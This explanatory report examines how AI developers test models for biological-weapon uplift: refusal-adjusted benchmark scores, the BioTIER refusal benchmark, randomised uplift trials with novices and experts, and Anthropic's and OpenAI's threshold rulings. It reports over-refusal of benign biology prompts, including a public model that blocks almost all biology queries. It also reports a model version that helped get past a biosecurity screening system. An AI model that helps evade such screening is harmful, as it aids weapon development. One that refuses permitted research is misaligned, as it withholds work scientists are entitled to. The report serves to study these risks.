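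OpenAI deals with the problem by calculating a second score to estimate the capability that safety training may be hiding. OpenAI cannot know how the model would have answered the questions it refused, so it assumes the worst case and counts every refusal as a correct answer. For GPT-Rosalind-6 this gives 85.0%. The true figure should then lie between 78.3% and 85.0%, at least for this way of running the test.

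OpenAI's indicative mark for High capability on this test is 80%. GPT-Rosalind-6 scores below the mark if refusals earn nothing and above it if they count as correct. If OpenAI used the first method, it could bring a model below the mark by training it to refuse more often, without removing its knowledge. Under that method, GPT-6 Astra's 63.3% would look comfortably safe. Someone who stole the weights might get answers that the official product withholds, so a developer deciding how well to protect those weights also needs to know what the model could do if it didn't refuse.

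Counting refusals as correct works well for ruling a capability out. If a model stays below the mark even with full credit for every refusal, answering those questions could not have raised its score above the mark. The method gives much weaker evidence that a capability exists, because a model that knew no biology and refused every question would score 100%. The adjusted score therefore becomes harder to interpret as the refusal rate rises. The uncertainty is modest at a refusal rate of 9.4%, but would be considerable at GPT-6 Astra's 29.2%.

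SecureBio, by contrast, leaves refused questions out of its scores. This avoids crediting the model for answers it never gave, but it assumes that the model would have done about as well on those questions as on the others. That assumption may be wrong, because a model is more likely to refuse the most sensitive questions, which could be harder or easier than the rest. OpenAI's and SecureBio's figures are therefore not directly comparable, even when both groups describe them as adjusted for refusals.

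After the adjustment, GPT-Rosalind-6 scored above OpenAI's marks for High capability in three of four evaluations, and OpenAI kept its High classification. The four were probably the first in the card's list: the two tests on laboratory protocols and troubleshooting, the knowledge test, and a set of virology questions. OpenAI evidently treats the marks as indicators to weigh together. If each of these skills were strictly necessary for the capability, a single score below its mark would have ruled it out. According to Infobae's summary of the card, the tests measure specific capabilities and do not fully examine whether the model could cause biological harm.

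### What BioTIER measures

Some tests measure whether a model responds to a request, regardless of what it knows. Marshall and colleagues designed BioTIER, a set of 542 prompts, for this purpose. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the prompts by hand, and each prompt had to pass three rounds of expert review. The prompts fall into three groups. The first has 249 prompts on a narrow range of topics with catastrophic potential, which models should refuse to answer for general users. The second has 149 prompts about research with notable potential for misuse, which verified scientists should be able to discuss with a model. The third has 144 benign prompts, some of them close to the boundary, and a model should answer all of them.

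BioTIER produces two scores. BioTIER-refuse is the share of the 398 prompts in the first two groups that the model refuses, and BioTIER-permit is the share of the benign prompts that it answers. A model that refused everything would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 had a BioTIER-refuse score near 99% but answered only 37.3% of the benign prompts on 29 October 2026. A week later it answered 56.7%, while its BioTIER-refuse score barely changed.

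Claude Opus 5.5 also has one of the highest scores on the VCT, which tests virology knowledge, yet it refuses nearly every hazardous request. Refusals are evidence of a model's propensity, so a developer cannot use them to argue that the model is below a capability threshold. Conversely, a weak model may answer every hazardous prompt and get a very poor BioTIER-refuse score without giving anyone useful help.

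Refusal rates can also change without any change to the model. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 46% of the hazardous prompts when SecureBio first tested it and 74% when SecureBio tested it again. The model wrote its own refusals in the first test, but nearly all the refusals in the second came from a filter that blocked the request, so Google had probably added or tightened a layer around the model. The BioTIER-refuse score of xAI's Grok 4.7 fell from 88.5% in early October to about 80% a month later. A refusal score in a system card describes the product around the time of its release, and the product may behave quite differently a few months later.

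GPT-6.2 Astra changed even faster, while OpenAI was preparing to release it. One of SecureBio's agent tests measures whether a model can get past a biosecurity screening system. A version without any safeguards scored 69.8%. Another version, with the filters off but the model's own safety training in place, should have refused. Earlier models had refused every time, but this one refused only 2.1% of the requests. In some runs it replaced the dangerous material with something harmless and then helped. SecureBio still considered this risky because a user could apply the same help to the original material. After SecureBio told OpenAI, the company supplied an updated version that refused every request.

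## Trials that compare people with and without a model

Tests of a model on its own leave out the person who would use it. In early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions from their own specialties. METR (2026) points out that this result did not show whether a novice could use AI to do laboratory work they otherwise couldn't do. Researchers test this with *uplift trials*, in which some people attempt a task with a model and others without one.

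### How a trial works

Organisers assign participants to groups at random. If participants chose for themselves whether to use a model, the more able or more motivated ones might mostly choose it, and the results would reflect differences between the people as well as the effect of the model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest laboratory trial so far. An independent statistician divided its 153 participants using random numbers from a public source, so the research team could not influence who got a model.

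The control group gets whatever the organisers count as the baseline, usually the internet without AI. Hong and colleagues therefore had to block chatbots and the AI summaries in search results. They also blocked email and messaging, and participants could read online forums but not post on them. A novice outside the trial could ask strangers for help, so participants were probably a little worse off. In an exit survey, four of the 76 people in the control group said they had occasionally used AI tools anyway. Excluding those four did not change the conclusions.

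Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so every trial needs a proxy task. Some trials have participants do harmless physical work that resembles the dangerous kind, while others have them write a plan that experts grade. Physical work shows clearly whether a participant succeeded, but only at the harmless substitute. A written plan can deal with a real weapon, but nobody tests whether it would work.

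Organisers also choose an *endpoint*, the result that will decide the trial, before they collect any data. Hong and colleagues recorded success on five tasks, progress through 22 steps, the time people took and the number of attempts they made. With so many measures, the group with models would probably do better on a few by luck alone, and a team that chose among them afterwards could report uplift where there was none. Hong and colleagues therefore registered completion of all three core tasks as their one primary endpoint in advance. They lowered the pass mark for one task after the laboratory work had finished, but the people analysing the data still did not know who had used a model, so they could not have chosen the new mark to favour either group.

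Scorers should not know which group a piece of work comes from, because someone who expects models to help may mark the model group's work more generously. In Hong and colleagues' trial, two couriers collected samples under code names and mixed the two groups' samples before anyone assessed them. Participants always know whether they have a chatbot, which might affect how hard they try.

Dropouts can also distort a result. If struggling participants quit more often in one group, that group will look better than it was. In the laboratory trial, 25 people dropped out or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counted all of them as failures.

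### Earlier trials

In 2024 RAND and OpenAI published two of the first uplift trials on biological weapons, both based on written work. RAND found no statistically significant difference between attack plans written with a model and those written with only the internet. Scores were slightly lower with one of the two models it tried and slightly higher with the other. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biology experts who had doctorates and 50 students. Access to the model raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain either one. RAND's participants used public models that refused some requests, while OpenAI's used a research version with fewer safeguards. The refusals make RAND's result weaker evidence of what its models could have contributed.

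Trials with physical work were rare and very small. In a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for example, ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a biology task. Those with a model tended to do better, but ten people are too few to tell whether the model helped.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the eight-week trial that Hong and colleagues report. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. About half came from biological subjects, so they would fit OpenAI's description of a novice with a basic relevant background. Another third came from other technical subjects and would fit only Anthropic's description.

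The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 sessions of four hours each. They attempted five tasks that together model the production of a virus. For each task they had a goal but no instructions, and they could try as often as they liked. One group had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. All three companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which helped fund the trial. It was one of two funders with a representative on the advisory board, but the funders had no authority over the design.

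Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). People with models were 0.79 times as likely to finish (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The data are reasonably compatible with models cutting people's chances of finishing by three quarters, making them more than two and a half times as likely to finish, or anything in between. The result is not evidence of uplift, since slightly fewer people finished with a model. It doesn't exclude uplift either, because the model group would have been ahead if two more of its members had finished.

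Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to succeed. They planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At those rates, about 150 participants would have given the trial 90% *power*, meaning a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large. But the tasks were much harder for novices than the team's expert advisers and pilot tests had suggested. At the control group's actual completion rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

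The trial does make a large *absolute* gain unlikely. A standard calculation from the same counts puts the true difference between 10 percentage points in favour of the control group and 7 points in favour of the group with models. The team had planned for a gain of about 22 points. Outside forecasters had also expected a larger gain than the trial found. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* describes a survey of 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecasts were 12% without models and 27% with them. Both groups of participants fell well short of those figures, so the forecasters underestimated how hard the work was and overestimated how much the models would help.

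Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the evidence from all five tasks in a *post hoc* analysis, one that was not part of the original plan. Their statistical method uses results from each task to refine the estimates for the others, and accounts for differences in participants' ability. They estimate that a person with a model would be 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind as a person without one, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit happens to match the one for the primary endpoint, which was calculated differently.) If the method's assumptions hold, there is about an 85% chance that the models helped at all, and an effect above 2.62 is unlikely.

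A post-hoc estimate deserves less trust than a registered one, because analysts can try several methods and pick the one that gives the most interesting answer. Here, the other methods the team tried gave broadly similar pooled results. The estimate also covers only one task. Three independent gains of that size would compound to a ratio of 2.9, but the same method gives only 1.32 for the three core tasks together, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. This is probably partly because the same few people tended to succeed at every task.

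The clearest benefit came in one of the more basic tasks, where 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group. They also succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance. It was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, but excluding the others loses part of the benefit of random assignment. With this many comparisons, an occasional significant result should also be expected by chance.

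People with models also got further before they stopped, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked across four tasks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes this as a positive trend, though not statistically significant. Partial progress could matter for a real attacker, who would not have to stop after eight weeks. But it could matter very little if people tend to fail at the last steps, and the trial was too short to show which is true.

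### Bad advice and unskilled hands

One explanation for the low completion rates is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and find hard to put into words. Some of the participants' reports fit this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment. Between the second week and the eighth, people with models came to think the models were helping them less, while the control group grew more convinced that a model would have helped.

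The models' advice was also often wrong. Joe Torres, one of the senior authors, told the Hindustan Times (*How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*) that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Hong and colleagues found that participants with models ordered their first materials sooner than the control group but were no more likely to order the right ones. Novices usually have no way to check for mistakes that a trained biologist might have noticed.

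In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues published an analysis by SecureBio and RAND of the participants' conversations with the models. They concluded from how often the models gave incorrect advice that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. Their chart shows model advice becoming more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026, and they give the example of a question that a newer model answered correctly and a mid-2025 model did not.

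The two explanations lead to different expectations about newer models. If the participants failed because they lacked practical skill, a more accurate chatbot would have made little difference. If the chatbot misled them, the same people might do considerably better with a model from 2026, even with no more practical skill. Rodriguez and colleagues' analysis makes the second explanation more credible, so developers have less reason to take lasting reassurance from the 2025 result.

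But bad advice from chatbots cannot explain why the control group did so poorly, since those participants had no chatbots. The work was hard for novices with or without a model, and correct advice might have removed one obstacle and left them stuck at the next. More accurate answers to questions from 2025 also don't show that more people would finish the work. Only another trial could show how much the improvement helps novices.

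### Computer-based tasks

Uplift was much larger in a study of "in silico" work, meaning work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices questions and problems from eight sets of biology tasks relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without scientific backgrounds did the written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without models. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming experience did the coding and longer problem-solving tasks, and most did just one.

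Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is a ratio of odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and just over 17% with models, so people with models were right roughly three and a half times as often but still got most answers wrong.

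People with models did better than the control group on seven of the eight sets. The exception was a long virology problem on which both groups scored between 50% and 60%. Everyone who attempted it had received the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the models' advantage. If they are right, much of the uplift elsewhere may have come from finding the right source rather than from understanding it. The evidence for this is limited because the organisers accidentally left out part of the problem's instructions.

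Novices with models also beat the experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, they scored 27.7%, compared with 22.2% for experts and 5.1% for novices without models. The experts could use the internet but not AI, and they had 15 to 30 minutes per question. The comparison therefore shows that a novice with a model can outscore an expert without one on hard written questions. It did not measure how the same experts would do with a model, which a developer worried about trained attackers would need to know.

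Models often scored higher alone than novices did with a model's help. On a molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49.2%, while novices using models scored 25.3%. Hindustan Times reports a larger gap in virology, where the latest models alone scored between 55% and 61%. But the novices used models from mid-2025, so part of that gap is due to newer models rather than to the novices.

A novice who copied the best model's answers would have outscored most participants on such tests. Zhang and colleagues found that those who deferred more to the models tended to do better. But participants had no easy way to know which answers to trust, and about half of those who used models expressed uncertainty when comparing different models' answers. Even when people with models said they were completely sure, they were right only about 45% of the time. Such confident mistakes can waste weeks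 in a laboratory, so they matter more there than on a written test, where each loses a mark.

The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, where novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues see this as a sign that conversation between a person and a model helps on open-ended problems. A simpler possible explanation is that a few participants found questions from the test online, which led the organisers to stop collecting data on it early.

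Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of the participants with models gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the safeguards. This is weaker evidence against the safeguards than it sounds. Many of the questions concerned ordinary laboratory troubleshooting, which a chatbot might answer for any student, so the participants may never have run into a safeguard. The figure also comes from an analysis of what participants wrote about their work, and someone who had trouble might not have mentioned it.

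### Planning trials by developers

Developers run their own smaller trials, usually asking people to write a plan for obtaining or making a biological weapon, and report them in system cards. Zhang and colleagues say that Anthropic's trials for Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 found notable uplift for novices, and that the Claude 4 result contributed to its decision to apply stronger protections to Claude Opus 4. They also criticise earlier trials of this kind for having as few as eight to ten participants. Anthropic acknowledged in March 2025 that even the best plan in its novice trial contained critical mistakes that would have made it fail. Meta ran a novice trial for Llama 4 but published no figures.

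Anthropic's later trials also included experts. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reported that people with doctorates scored 1.97 times as high on a virus-related planning task with the model as with only the internet. In 2026, Anthropic ran a trial of 33 biologists with doctorates for Claude Mythos Preview. Those with a model scored 64% of full marks, and those with only the internet scored 37%. The difference was statistically significant, but the graders considered none of the plans fully workable.

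These results matter for the thresholds on novel weapons, and experts may gain more from a model than novices do. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, the experts' gain in accuracy was more than three times the students', although both gains may be due to chance. But a plan can score higher without being more likely to produce a weapon. If a rubric gives marks for 20 elements, a plan with 18 of them still fails, as a plan with ten would, if it contains one fatal mistake.

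The *Beam Model Technical Report* shows how hard it is to interpret a very small trial. Reflection gave 20 people without scientific backgrounds five hours each to write a plan for making a known and dangerous virus, using only their assigned model, either Beam or Kimi K3. The participants did not know which model they had. An expert checked the plans against 14 weighted indicators that a workable plan would need.

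The average score was 6.6 with Kimi K3 and 0.4 with Beam. But eight of the ten people with Kimi K3 and nine of the ten with Beam scored zero, so the median was zero in both groups. One person with Kimi K3 scored 56, and without that person the group's average would have been about 1.1. The *Beam Model Technical Report* calls the result slight but not statistically significant evidence that Beam is safer than Kimi K3, and concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift.

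That conclusion goes further than the data, because the trial had no internet-only group. The person who scored 56 may also be the most important participant. An attack needs only one capable attacker, so the best result a model makes possible matters at least as much as the average. If one novice in ten could produce a good plan with Beam, a group of ten would contain no such person about 35% of the time.

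Beam's low scores may also partly reflect refusals. Beam refused 64.6% of the hazardous prompts in BioTIER, while Kimi K3 refused at most 35.9%. The two models scored about the same on the text-only part of the Virology Capabilities Test (52% for Beam and 50.5% for Kimi K3). Participants with Beam may therefore have received less help despite its similar knowledge of virology. Whether low scores reflect refusals or a lack of knowledge is particularly important for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can train it to stop refusing.

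### Why the results differ

| Trial | Participants | Comparison | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts and 50 students | GPT-4 or internet only | Written answers | Small gains, not significant |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Mid-2025 models or internet only | Laboratory work | 5.2% finished with models, 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Mid-2025 models or internet only | Questions and computer-based problems | About 17% accuracy with models, 5% without |
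| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | 33 experts | Model or internet only | Written plans | 0.64 with a model, 0.37 without |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | 20 novices | Beam or Kimi K3 | Written plans | Median of zero with both |

The laboratory trial and Zhang and colleagues' study used much the same models from mid-2025, so the age of the models cannot explain why their results differ. It may well explain part of why OpenAI found small gains in 2024 and Anthropic found larger ones in 2026, though the two companies also used different tasks and scoring.

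The most obvious difference is between physical and written work. Someone with a chatbot can copy an answer into a form without understanding it, and the answer scores the same as if they had understood it. In a laboratory, the same person has to act on the answer, notice when something goes wrong and describe the problem well enough to get useful advice. In the laboratory trial, two in five participants with models never uploaded an image, so they relied on their own descriptions of what they saw.

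The endpoints differ just as much, and this alone could make the results seem to conflict. Zhang and colleagues gave credit for each correct answer, while Hong and colleagues required success at three tasks in a row. Suppose a project depended on three independent answers, with the accuracies that Zhang and colleagues found. About one person in 200 would get all three right with a model, and about one in 8,000 without. The model would make success roughly 40 times as likely, but in a trial with 75 people in each group, most often nobody in either group would succeed. Accuracy can therefore rise a lot with no visible gain in completion. Real tasks aren't independent, so the example only shows how far the two measures can diverge.

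The users probably differed as well. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants had experience in testing models and writing prompts, whereas everyone in the laboratory trial received only four hours of training in using AI. But participants in the laboratory trial who used models more did no better at the one task with enough successes to check. Using a model more might not help, or people who were stuck might have asked more questions, which would hide any benefit.

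Hong and colleagues followed 153 people, but their main estimate is imprecise because it uses only whether each person finished. Zhang and colleagues collected many answers from few people, and their results on the written questions come from just ten participants. It is therefore fairly certain that models helped these people with this kind of question, but less certain that another ten novices would gain as much.

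The laboratory trial is the more relevant of the two to whether a novice could make a weapon, since a weapon is a physical object. But it also left out parts of the problem. The organisers provided the laboratory and the materials, simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to join the steps into a complete project. The Forecasting Research Institute observes that working out what such a result means for biosecurity requires judgements about many factors outside the trial. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that a frontier model could do.

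The result also concerns models that developers have since replaced several times. By November 2026, nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial with models from 2026. Reflection says that it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models, but they are at an early stage. This problem is hard to avoid because trials take a long time. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026, and two new models came out while the participants were at work.

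Nobody seems to have published a randomised laboratory trial with trained biologists either. They already have the practical skills that the novices lacked, and they are better at spotting the plausible mistakes that Torres described. A trial that gave them a harder proxy task would test the kind of attacker that the thresholds for novel weapons describe, and might detect uplift well before another trial with undergraduates.

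## How a developer decides that the threshold has been reached

When a developer is ready to release a model, it usually has the model's exam scores, the opinions of some expert testers and perhaps the results of a small planning trial. None of these directly shows whether a biology graduate could make a weapon with the model's help, and a laboratory trial would take many months. Someone at the company must still decide whether the model has reached the threshold, and the decision depends heavily on what they are required to assume when the evidence is inconclusive.

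### Who decides, and what they have to show

At Anthropic, in-house specialists write up the test results and colleagues criticise the analysis. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the scaling policy, then makes the final decision, according to the *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's published report on its new model Claude Mythos 5. Every three to six months the company also publishes a Risk Report covering all its models. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve that report, and normally tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards.

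OpenAI has a similar arrangement. Its *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) explains that a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders advises the company's leadership on high-risk launches, and that a board committee oversees the decisions.

The people assessing a model can conclude that it has reached the threshold, that it has not, or that they cannot rule it out. If they cannot rule it out, the company's response depends on the burden of proof. Suppose they think there is a 30% chance that a model could significantly help a novice. A company that requires proof of danger before adding safeguards will release the model without them, while a company with the same evidence that requires proof of safety before leaving safeguards off will add them.

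In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began to require an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Under the policy in force in May 2025, Anthropic could deploy a model if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, or if they had passed one and the ASL-3 safeguards were in place. A model that might have crossed a threshold did not clearly meet the first condition, so Anthropic had to protect it as if it had.

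Leaning towards caution makes sense because a missing safeguard could contribute to a mass killing, while an unnecessary one annoys some scientists and costs money to run. If the first mistake is 100 times as bad as the second, and the safeguards work, a developer should add them whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds about 1%. The calculation changes for more drastic safeguards, because a filter that blocks most biology questions does much more damage to ordinary research than one that blocks a few.

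### Precaution for known weapons

In May 2025 Anthropic said it could no longer clearly rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the threshold for known weapons. It activated its ASL-3 protections for the model without concluding that the model had reached the threshold. Anthropic had ruled this out for every earlier model, and it could still do so for Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model that it released on the same day with its ordinary protections.

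That June, OpenAI prepared the public for a similar step, announcing that it expected its coming models to reach High in biology. It acknowledged that its assessments relied on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how people would make biological weapons and could not definitively predict real misuse. But it was unwilling to wait for an attack before deciding how strong the safeguards should be. It had already added early versions of these safeguards to models such as o3, which it still rated below High.

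A month later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, and rated it High as a precaution. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Both companies had to decide without results from a large laboratory trial. Active Site ran one that summer, and it later found no clear benefit to novices from models of roughly this generation. The precautions may have come too early for these models, although the trial was too imprecise to exclude a moderate effect. The result shows why readers should not treat a precautionary rating as a finding that novices gained anything.

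### How the rulings became firmer

During 2026 Anthropic gradually moved from saying it could not rule out that its models had crossed the threshold for known weapons to judging that one had. *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary of Anthropic's assessments, says Claude Mythos Preview, from April, had "likely crossed" it. In June Anthropic wrote that it was difficult to say with full confidence whether Claude Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold, but that it would treat the model as having the capability. It said the same of Claude Opus 5 in July. In September it judged outright that Claude Mythos 5.1 had the capability.

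Nobody had published a new laboratory trial in the meantime, so the firmer wording did not come from direct evidence about novices. Anthropic's reasoning for Mythos 5 drew on three kinds of automated test relevant to known weapons, which gave mixed results. On two long virology tasks the model scored 0.91 and 0.77, on either side of Anthropic's mark of 0.80 for notable capability. It scored far above the expert average on the Virology Capabilities Test. On a test of getting past a biosecurity screening system, it succeeded for only two of ten targets and missed the lower of Anthropic's two marks, which required all ten.

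The two low scores did not change Anthropic's decision. Anthropic attributed the 0.77 to Mythos 5's shorter answers, which leave out small steps that the scoring rewards. More importantly, Mythos 5 was generally stronger than earlier models for which the company had not ruled out the capability, so Anthropic would classify it the same way "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary". On this reasoning, once a developer fails to rule out a capability for one model, every stronger successor gets the same rating unless there is compelling evidence against it.

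That default is sensible, since a model that is better at almost everything is unlikely to have become worse at this. But it means that the ruling on a new model contains little new information. Anthropic says that if it already has the protections a threshold calls for, it may spend less effort analysing whether a model has crossed it, because the answer matters less to its overall assessment of risk. This saves effort when the safeguards would be the same either way, but anyone who wants to know whether AI helps novices make weapons will need other evidence.

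OpenAI has kept its recent models at High. It gave this rating to GPT-Rosalind-6 on 30 October 2026 and later to GPT-6.2 Astra. Infobae reports that OpenAI rates GPT-Rosalind-6 as Critical in cybersecurity, so one model can be at different levels for different dangers. Organisations that OpenAI approves to use GPT-Rosalind-6 must show a legitimate mission in the life sciences, control who has access, and have a qualified person review the model's results before using them to guide experiments.

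| Date | Model | Ruling on known weapons | Ruling on novel weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Cannot rule out | Not reached, under an older threshold |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High, as a precaution | Below Critical |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Likely reached | Not reached |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Treated as reached | Not reached, but much less clearly than before |
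| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Treated as reached | Not reached |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Reached | Not reached, with some uncertainty |
| October 2026 | GPT-Rosalind-6 | High | Below Critical |

### The evidence on Mythos 5 and novel weapons

The threshold for novel weapons is now the one seriously in dispute. Anthropic had decided that Claude Mythos Preview fell short of it, although biologists with doctorates wrote considerably better plans with the model's help than without it. Mythos 5 was harder to judge. Anthropic released the same weights in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is public and has extra safeguards, while Mythos 5 has some of those safeguards lifted and is available only to vetted partners.

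Anthropic's clearest evidence that the model might have crossed the threshold came from an exercise about protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Six biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert in using language models, and each pair had 16 hours to design a complete strategy. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, two of them world-leading, and the other three were general microbiologists. Independent experts graded the strategies, and two of the three pairs with a general microbiologist scored higher than all three pairs with a plant disease specialist on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

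Anthropic concludes that the model may have cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That would be close to what the threshold describes, but six pairs are very few. If specialist training made no difference and the ranking were random, generalists would take the top two places one time in five, so the result fits equal ability well. The result would also be unsurprising if the specialists kept a modest advantage. No pairs worked without the model, so the exercise also doesn't show that specialists would normally have won.

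Two automated tests used unpublished data from Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, so that the model could not have memorised the answers. In one, a model had to predict which modified versions of a harmless virus used in gene therapy would assemble correctly. Mythos 5 did best of the models tested. It also did as well when Anthropic supplied potentially misleading training data, which made several earlier models do worse. Anthropic took this as a sign of better scientific judgement. The other test involved designing and analysing RNA sequences, and Mythos 5 scored above the 90th percentile of 57 human participants at prediction. Anthropic regards both skills as necessary but not sufficient for designing something new.

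The human testers were impressed but found serious faults. Several said the model did work they would otherwise have sought from a specialist consultant. In a trial of biological attack scenarios, five teams of three reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but stress-testing found critical gaps in every plan. In a chemical trial, seven chemists with the model did better than three with only the internet, though a comparison group of three supports only a rough conclusion.

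Anthropic gives two main reasons for concluding that Mythos 5 did not cross the threshold. First, the model rarely produced ideas that the reviewers considered new. It was good at combining and extending published work, but when it went further, people needed their own expertise to tell promising ideas from speculation. Second, its strategic judgement was poor. It tended to accept whatever plan a user proposed, sometimes carried out plans after identifying flaws in them, and underestimated how mistakes add up over a long project. Both weaknesses bear on whether the model could replace a world-leading specialist, who is valuable largely for original ideas and good judgement.

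Anthropic's other arguments are less convincing for this threshold. It points out that AI systems usually do worse in real work than in tests, and that getting the best science out of a model still takes a scientist, an expert in language models and repeated attempts. This would stop many users, but the threshold is about a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs, which could presumably hire someone who is good with chatbots. Anthropic also expects that better software and prompting could reduce some of the faults its testers found, such as invented citations.

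Before the release, Anthropic could not test in a laboratory whether the designs worked, so it had to rely on reviewers' opinions of the written plans.

### Significant uplift below the threshold

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not cross the threshold for novel weapons, though it wrote in the same document that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". These statements are consistent because a model crosses the threshold only if it can *replace* a scarce specialist, and it can help a great deal without doing that.

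As an invented example, suppose a well-funded team has a 20% chance of developing a new weapon with a world-leading specialist and a 1% chance without one. A model that raises the chance without the specialist to 5% makes the team five times as likely to succeed, which would ordinarily count as significant uplift. But 5% is still far below 20%, so the model has not replaced the specialist. If the model also raises the chance with the specialist from 20% to 40%, that increase doesn't count towards the threshold, because the team already has the specialist. It may still be the more dangerous effect, since it adds 20 percentage points rather than four.

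Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 can probably speed up expert teams developing a new biological weapon and materially increase their chances of success. But it thinks the model is too weak at generating ideas and recovering from serious errors to substitute for most kinds of world-class expertise.

Anthropic adds, however, that such substitution may now be possible "in a few areas". A team may need its specialist for only one part of a project. If the model can replace the specialist there and the team can do the rest, the team could complete the project without recruiting anyone, which is what the threshold describes. Whether Mythos 5 crossed the threshold therefore depends partly on which areas these are, and the public evidence does not show which they are.

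The ruling had surprisingly little effect on the public product. Fable 5 came with new biology filters, and when a query triggers them in Anthropic's apps, a less capable Claude model answers instead. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says the company deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at launch. The company was worried that sophisticated attackers could disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research, and it cited an American intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. If a model does cross the threshold, Anthropic plans to apply protections of at least ASL-3 strength to more kinds of use, and it had already done much of this.

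A ruling that Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold would have mattered more for the security of the weights. Anthropic kept its existing security controls and conceded that a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to the model's unrestricted biological abilities, for instance by stealing the weights. For models above the threshold, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry have security that stops such attackers. In its Risk Reports, it must discuss whether its models have crossed a threshold and whether it meets the matching standard. If it had ruled that Mythos 5 crossed the threshold, it would probably have had to admit that it did not meet that standard.

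*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, takes the Mythos 5 case as a sign that developers now make many of their real decisions before a model has clearly crossed a threshold. It proposes keeping the existing thresholds as red lines and adding warning levels between them, based on how far a model reduces particular bottlenecks. Anthropic would then have a name for its finding about Mythos 5 and a response it had chosen in advance. But each added level would also create another boundary for the developer to interpret.

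### The change of wording

Anthropic published its ruling on Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, two weeks after the current threshold for novel weapons took effect. To meet the revised threshold, a model must provide help that can replace a scarce specialist, whereas significant help was enough before. The revision also lowered the required harm to the level of COVID-19.

Anthropic described this change in two ways. On its policy page, it wrote that the update "revises" the threshold to better track the danger it had in mind. Two days after the update, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, it called the change a clarification of what it had always intended. It added that it believed its earlier arguments that a model had not crossed the old threshold would also work for the new one. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes in companies' terms,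 reproduces the system card passage.

Only some earlier arguments that a model was below the threshold still apply under the new definition. If a developer showed that its model gave no significant help, that argument still holds, because a model that barely helps cannot replace a leading expert. But it is no longer enough to argue that the model could not contribute to a weapon *far worse* than COVID-19, because a weapon of similar severity now meets the threshold.

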